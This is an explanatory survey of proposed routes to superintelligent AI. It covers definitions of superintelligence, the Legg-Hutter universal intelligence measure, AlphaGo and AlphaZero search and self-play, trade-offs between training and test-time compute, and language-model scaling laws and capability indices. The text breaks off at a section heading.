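# Pathways to superintelligent AI: search, verification, learning and scaling

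## What superintelligence means and which routes to it are proposed

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability across nearly all domains. It would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks. Writers have speculated about such machines since at least the 1960s. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI within the next decade, and some researchers have started to ask what would come after it.

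In their survey *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI. How far off ASI is depends partly on which technical routes work and partly on how one defines superintelligence.

### Three definitions

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

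*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relaxes "all" slightly by defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The earlier paper explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

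Genewein and colleagues compare the system with organized groups of people, the kind of entity that Bostrom set aside. On virtually all tasks, their ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. The imagined experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because otherwise they could win by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

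The forecast depends on whether one uses the second or third definition. Suppose that AI stalls at roughly human level, so that no single system is smarter than a capable person, but available computation keeps growing. Developers could then run more and more copies. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the AI "population" might grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn ten thousand copies into more than six million in two years. If the copies can divide up work as a company does, together they might outperform any human organisation. That would be ASI by the third definition, but doubtful at best by Bostrom's, since one would have to argue that the copies together count as an intellect.

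Conversely, a single system far cleverer than any person in nearly every field would meet Bostrom's definition, but it might still be unable to complete the work that twenty thousand people would do in a decade.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the book's three types of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what humans do but faster, collective superintelligence joins many smaller intellects, and quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Collectives, such as many copies of one system, do best on work that splits into parallel parts. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a bit sooner than one person, whereas a person running at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner.

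Phil Goetz, a commenter on the guide, is even more pessimistic. Goetz counted significant advances in four lists, found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Goetz had not put the data online, and other commenters suggested instead that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Bad organisation would mainly hold back collectives, but a shortage of easy discoveries would also slow a lone genius.

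In the third definition, Genewein and colleagues take the best that a large group can achieve to mean the best by any method, including handing the problem to its most brilliant member. So on problems that cannot be divided into parts, a million copies of an average mind would still have to beat the best human alive. It seems that mass copying could meet this definition on a great deal of research and engineering work, but nobody has shown the much stronger claim that it could do so on "virtually all tasks".

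### Agents, rewards and a measure without humans in it

All three definitions measure intelligence against people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define it without that comparison. Their proposal rests on a few ideas from machine learning, which they illustrate with a small game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, a player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

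The player is the agent, and the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is an action, the result of the toss is an observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1.

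Suppose that the coins are loaded, each landing heads 80 percent of the time, and nobody tells the player. A program can still learn to play well by keeping a table of just three numbers, its average winnings so far from each guess. Nine times out of ten it makes the guess with the highest average, and otherwise it guesses at random so that it keeps trying the alternatives. After enough rounds, the averages for 0, 1 and 2 approach 4, 32 and 64 cents, and the program has settled on 2 as its usual guess.

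This is reinforcement learning, which means changing behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. The table is a tiny model, a set of adjustable numbers that determines what the program does. Adjusting those numbers is called training. A large language model has billions of them, called parameters. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then typically train it further, often by reinforcement learning, and freeze the parameters before release.

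Being good at one game says little about being good at others. Legg and Hutter therefore add up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment in $E$, the set of all computable environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. This measure defines intelligence as expected success over all possible tasks, with simple tasks counting for more.

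There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Giving simpler environments more weight ensures that an agent that generally bets on simple explanations scores well, as it should.

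*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula. This objection matters because changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. $K$ is also somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the programming language used to measure program length, although switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, note that theorists often treat this difference as irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice.

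The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's. In the coin game, AIXI would:

- begin with every computable hypothesis about the coins (fair, loaded, loaded on every seventh toss, and so on), giving shorter ones more credence;
- after each toss, shift credence towards the hypotheses that predicted the result;
- work through all possible future guesses and outcomes, and make the guess with the highest expected total reward.

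A specialist can still beat AIXI in some particular environment. No agent beats it on the weighted sum.

Nobody can build AIXI, even with faster computers. To be sure that a program is the shortest one with a given output, one has to rule out all the shorter ones, but no general procedure can tell which of those will ever stop. So $K$ is not computable, and neither is anything that needs its exact value. Even if $K$ were known, working through every possible future would be infeasible. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for only linear gains. The universal intelligence measure is also computable only asymptotically, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, so a usable test has to rely on an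 approximation.

For forecasting, the theory provides a scale that extends far above any existing system and has no obvious step at the human level. It does not establish where humans fall on that scale. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since the human brain is quite specialised for processing human senses.

### Superhuman in one domain

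The measure gives little credit for excelling at a single task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that a simple program that keeps a table of actions and average rewards, much like the one in the coin game, has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while engineers would have to adapt Deep Blue to the new rules.

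The "Levels of AGI" scheme by Morris and colleagues is less mathematical, but it also grades performance and generality separately. In the version of its table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the top performance grade means outperforming all humans. The narrow column lists AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish at that grade. The general column lists only ASI there, marked "not yet achieved".

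Language models are harder to place because their abilities are broad but uneven. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such systems on ten cognitive faculties, including reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and comparing each score with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. By this standard, the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are strong evidence about reasoning and problem solving but weak evidence about the other faculties. The paper also reports large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. Even a perfect profile would fall short of ASI on the third definition, because the profile compares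 a system with individual adults rather than with a research field.

### Four mechanisms and four pathways

Proposed routes from present systems to superintelligence repeatedly rely on a few mechanisms. One is search, which means generating many candidates, such as moves, answers or programs, and keeping the best by some test. Genewein and colleagues note that learning can be described as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through possible futures, which would explain why more computation might produce more intelligence. They add that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, so most of the gain comes from choosing where to search.

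A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a candidate answer is correct, such as a unit test for software or a proof checker for mathematics. An AI system can use the result to choose one answer among many, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In open-ended learning, the list of tasks keeps growing. The system, or a second system working against it, produces new problems that are hard but learnable, so that there is always something left to learn.

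Scaling means using larger models, more data and more computation. As these inputs have grown, performance has often improved along fairly regular curves that forecasters can extend.

Search, verification, learning and scaling work together and are rarely used alone. AlphaZero, for instance, searches for good moves, uses the rules of the game to determine who won, and plays against itself so that it always has a suitable opponent, all of which takes a great deal of computation.

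Genewein and colleagues divide the routes differently, into four pathways from AGI to ASI. The first is further scaling of computation, models and data. Search and verification are part of this pathway because human text is running short. A model can use extra computation to improve its own outputs, and if developers have a way to tell the good outputs from the bad, they can train the next model on the good ones.

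The second pathway is a new paradigm that departs sharply from today's large pretrained networks. Candidates include systems built around explicit world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. Such a system could search through predicted futures before acting. Genewein and colleagues consider this pathway close to impossible to forecast.

In the third pathway, superintelligence emerges from a collective of AGI agents, perhaps organised like a firm or a market. The whole population searches, and it needs some way to recognise which member has found something. The last pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This is also a search, through programs and designs, and it is hard to verify whether a new system is more capable in general or only better at the test.

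The pathways overlap. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists the same four but puts test-time search, the searching a model does while it answers, under paradigm shift. Genewein and colleagues mention extra computation at answering time both under scaling and as an evolution of the current paradigm. The classification affects forecasting because, by their account, scaling is the only pathway with a historical record to which a forecasting model can be fitted. Forecasters who count test-time search as scaling will be inclined to extrapolate from that record, which they could not do if they counted it as a new paradigm.

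The pathways can also operate at the same time and compound one another's effects, so a forecast based on only one may underestimate the pace of progress. They share a weakness that Genewein and colleagues call the Evaluation Problem. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability that keeps working above the human level and produces results fast enough to train on. Without such a test, they warn, improvement may stall, or a system may keep improving at the wrong thing.

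## Search and self-play in games with fixed rules

Board games were among the first tests of machine intelligence, partly because their rules are short and the result is clear. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer might play chess, and by the end of that decade Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that improved with practice. In 2017 a single learning algorithm reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each within a day of training. It combined search with self-play, in which a system trains on games against itself.

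### Why brute force fails in Go

A program can represent the possible futures of a game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move, including the opponent's replies, is a branch to a new position. In principle, the program can follow every branch to the end of the game and then work backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the best result for itself and that its opponent will choose the move with the worst result for the program. This procedure is called minimax, and it would play perfectly if the program could finish the search.

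If a typical position has $b$ legal moves and a typical game lasts $d$ moves, the game tree contains about $b^d$ sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives $b$ as about 35 and $d$ as about 80 for chess, compared with 250 and 150 for Go. That makes more than $10^{123}$ sequences in chess and nearly $10^{360}$ in Go.

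A practical program has to search only part of the game tree. It can cut the depth by stopping after a few moves and using an evaluation function to estimate who is ahead. It can also cut the breadth by looking only at plausible moves. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method in chess, skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. For example, once one reply refutes a move, the program need not look at the other replies.

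Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined these shortcuts with speed. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that it examined 200 million positions a second, compared with Kasparov's two. It used a handcrafted evaluation function. Such functions score a position on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results.

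This approach did not carry over to Go. Without pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need about nine seconds to search every sequence of six moves, three by each side, in chess and about two weeks in Go. Each further move would multiply the work by 35 in chess and by 250 in Go. Stopping the search early did not help much either, because nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for Go. A chess program can start by counting the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and their worth depends on the stones around them.

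From 2006, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search to evaluate positions instead of applying a formula. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and averages the results. It plays more of these games from the moves that have done well so far. These programs reached strong amateur level, though they still relied on handcrafted patterns to pick plausible moves.

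### AlphaGo's learned evaluation

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search but used neural networks to choose and evaluate moves. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, which cut the breadth of the search. A value network estimated the winner from a position, which cut the depth.

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server, and it got 57 percent of them right. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and the developers adjusted its parameters to make moves that led to wins more likely. The resulting network beat the version trained only on expert moves in more than 80 percent of games.

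The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone but share the same winner, so a network trained on complete human games memorised their outcomes and did badly on new positions. Self-play could supply as much suitable data as Silver and colleagues needed, so they generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and training on these nearly eliminated the problem.

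In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, a feat that experts had thought at least a decade away. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 the following March. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but running its networks on one position took several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional evaluation.

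Human games still mattered at this stage, because the policy network trained to imitate them worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by self-play. The developers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### AlphaZero step by step

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) generalised it into AlphaZero, which could also learn chess and shogi.

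AlphaZero has one network with two outputs. Given a position $s$, the network returns a probability for each legal move and a value $v$, the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Both outputs are uninformative at first because the network's parameters start out random.

Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at each step taking the move $a$ that maximises

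$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of times simulations have taken it. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path. Unlike AlphaGo, the program plays no random games to the end.

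Suppose that a position has three legal moves and 16 visits so far, and that $c = 1$. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.2 × 4/3 = 0.27 | 0.22 |

The next simulation takes B, although the network initially favoured A. If B now leads to a position worth −0.75 to the player choosing the move, its average over six visits drops to 0. The totals become about 0.31, 0.18 and 0.22, so the following simulation goes back to A.

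The bonus also keeps the search from ignoring moves that the network underrates. An unvisited move with a probability of only 1 percent has a bonus of 0.04 after 16 visits to other moves, but 0.28 after 784. The search will eventually try the unvisited move unless another is clearly better.

After 800 simulations, the visits might stand at 200 for A, 560 for B and 40 for C. Dividing by 800 gives the search probabilities $\pi$: 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The program picks its move according to these, plays both sides to the end of the game in the same way, and records the result $z$. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

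$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, it is 0.81. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example it is 1.10, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network had produced 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 itself. The last term discourages needlessly large parameters.

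The adjusted network then guides the search in new games, which provide new training data, and the cycle repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated games only after it had won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best network. AlphaZero skipped this test and always used the latest parameters.

### How the loop can surpass its teachers

A network trained only to imitate experts is not rewarded for finding better moves than theirs, so their skill may limit its own. AlphaZero instead trains its network to imitate the program's own search, which usually finds stronger moves than the network's first guess because it examines what could happen next. Once the network has learned to choose those moves without searching, the next search starts from better guesses and finds even stronger moves for the network to imitate.

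This could go wrong if the network badly overrated some kind of position. The search would then share the mistake, and imitating the search would reinforce it. The result of the game provides a correction, since the rules, not the network's predictions, determine who won. The result is a perfect verifier of the whole game but a noisy one of any particular move, because every position on the winner's side gets the same $z$, including those just after a blunder that the opponent missed. Averaging out this noise takes a great many games.

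AlphaGo Zero's strength came from both its trained network and its search. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from rating differences, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75 percent of the time. When the final network simply played its most probable move, it rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo program that beat Fan Hui. The network had learned much of what earlier searches had found, but adding search during play still raised its rating to 5,185.

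To test the value of self-play, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

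A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games. This result is weaker evidence that human data does harm, because Master also kept handcrafted features and random playouts. Still, AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that had been unknown. It mastered "ladders", long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only late in training.

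AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated games in parallel. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate the same chess games. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, the fully trained system won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

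In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It could manage with fewer partly because its network directed the search to more promising lines. Silver and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero's search is less vulnerable to evaluation errors, because it averages over many positions and the errors tend to cancel. Stockfish's alpha-beta search picks out extreme values, so the largest error can reach the root.

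Although the algorithm was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Trading training for search

Computation can improve such a program either during training or while it chooses a move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the game of Hex to measure how computation at one stage substitutes for computation at the other. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The board can be any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the size of the network.

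Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots, and played them against one another. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted to results from the small boards also predicted performance on the larger ones well.

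Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 tree nodes per move. For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about 15 times less compute at test time, until its search had shrunk to a single node. This surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

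The trade-off also works in reverse. A developer without the compute for ten times the training can get the same strength from about 15 times the search, at least within the range that Jones tested. Which option uses less compute in total depends on how much the system plays, because training happens once but search is repeated on every move. Heavy search can therefore show early what a better-trained system will later do with less compute per move.

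It is less clear how far the numbers generalise. Hex has very simple rules, and on boards this small the best agents reached perfect play, so they could not improve further. Jones found no sudden jumps in ability but warned that this might be peculiar to Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extends the work to Connect Four and Pentago. If its scaling law also held for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to a hundred times larger could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger in the same training time. The paper leaves open whether it does, since those games are much bigger and work differently.

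### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from this history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as though they will always have today's computers, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system, and in the short term it does help. In the long run, according to Sutton, such systems level off, and a method that scales up search and learning overtakes them.

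Besides chess and Go, Sutton's examples are speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones. The lesson is bitter because researchers had spent years on the approach that lost.

Go fits this account better than chess does. Deep Blue won through massive search, but it also used extensive handcrafted chess knowledge and little learning. In Go, the program got stronger when researchers removed the human examples and most of the handcrafted features.

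Genewein and colleagues cite the bitter lesson as an argument for scaling, but they credit breakthroughs to more efficient search rather than to brute force. Search becomes more efficient through better initial guesses, simplified models that shrink the space of possibilities, and learned value estimates. Results from games support this view. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining almost 900 times fewer positions. In a comparison on one fixed set of self-play games, people's design choices also raised AlphaGo Zero's rating. A better type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

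The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Sutton recommends learning alongside search, and AlphaZero's guesses and value estimates themselves came from a huge amount of computation. Jones's exchange rate measures how much less search an agent needs when it has had more training. But computation did not supply the method. Self-play was decades old by 2017, and earlier Go programs that learned from it, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level. So a forecaster can extrapolate the growth of computation fairly well, but not the arrival of a method that uses it well.

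### What games provide

AlphaZero started with little knowledge of each game beyond its exact rules, which specified the legal moves, the position each would produce, when the game was over and who had won. Every simulation depended on these rules. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model in place of the rules, but it still trained on games that took little compute to run and were easy to score.

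Fast simulation matters because self-play needs so much practice. AlphaZero's full chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. At 80 moves a game and 800 simulations a move, that is nearly three trillion simulations. A drug developer cannot run even a thousand clinical trials to see which compound works best. Genewein and colleagues list organisms, economies and the weather among the systems that may be too complex to simulate precisely enough. If they are, experiments on them have to run in real time, however intelligent the experimenter is.

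Finally, the rules determine the result of a finished game. No comparable rules determine whether an essay is good or a company's strategy was wise, and a system trained on a poor substitute would learn to satisfy the substitute. The same limit applies to language models that sample many answers to a question, because the extra answers help only if there is a reliable way to pick out a good one.

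## Scaling up models, data and computation

Pretraining does not require a judge of good answers, because the text itself supplies the correct next token (a word or part of one). In 2020 researchers found that a model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computation used for training. Many forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate that curve or a similar one.

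### Power laws for prediction error

The usual measure of the error is cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. The loss is the average of these errors over all the tokens of a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25 percent would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50 percent the loss would be 0.69.

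Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$, as long as the model had enough text and computation:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a fitted constant of about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$. Similar laws held for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Using ten times as many parameters cut the loss by 16 percent, and using ten times as much computation cut it by 11 percent. Each further cut of 11 percent therefore requires ten times as much computation as the one before.

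Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network mattered little. A developer could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of a model far too expensive to try out.

### Model size against text

The 2020 paper also gave advice on how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

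$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, since nobody can predict every word. The other two terms add the loss caused by limited model size and limited text. The fitted values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model predicts the token and four when training adjusts the model. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test the formula, it used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size.

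| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters $N$ | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens $D$ | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations, $6ND$ | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Penalty for limited size, $A/N^a$ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text, $B/D^b$ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raises the predicted loss by 0.031, but the extra text lowers it by 0.088. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher, by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The practical rule became to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, increasing model size and training text in equal proportion.

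The fitted numbers were less reliable than the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them poorly and that its error margins were implausibly narrow. The corrected fit has $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$. It still favors Chinchilla, but the predicted advantage shrinks from 0.057 to 0.026. The correction matters more for long-range forecasts, since it reduces the most that further scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss from 0.25 to 0.16.

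### Which abilities a lower loss brings

We cannot tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can add, translate or write a working program. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If such jumps are common, researchers cannot predict them from a smooth loss curve.

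*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, attributed apparent jumps in models' abilities to the way they were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps became smooth curves.

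This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, so all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes right. Partial credit can also give early warning only if someone already knows which skill to track. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

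Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still regards loss as the central measure. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied the following month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but argues that it leaves out everything a model later learns through reinforcement learning.

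机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account, gives the reply's figures for four OpenAI models. The losses are for OpenAI's own code, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
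| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss, yet o1 scores more than 15 points higher. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The index tries to solve a practical problem. Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time: at first every model fails, and a year or two later every good model passes. To compare models that never took the same test, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$ and that benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

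$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 23 percent and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) would score 88 percent. Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The public index rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

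A single capability score hides differences between models. Claude models do better than their score predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and few of them resemble ordinary work. Scores for old models are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Chinchilla 111 (interval 90–116) and Gopher 104 (interval 82–110).

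The index is more useful for trends. The best available model's score rose by about 0.55 units a year, or 13 points on the public scale. Epoch AI found that this growth almost doubled in speed in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The method for detecting such changes needs care, because it detected a change in 38 percent of the simulations by Ho and colleagues in which nothing had changed.

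A straight-line forecast from late 2025 would have been too low. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in early 2025, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4 in autumn 2026. That is a rise of 39 points, whereas a rate of 13 points a year would have given a little over 20. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration, which may explain part of the difference but probably not most of it.

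### Effective compute and the argument for superintelligence

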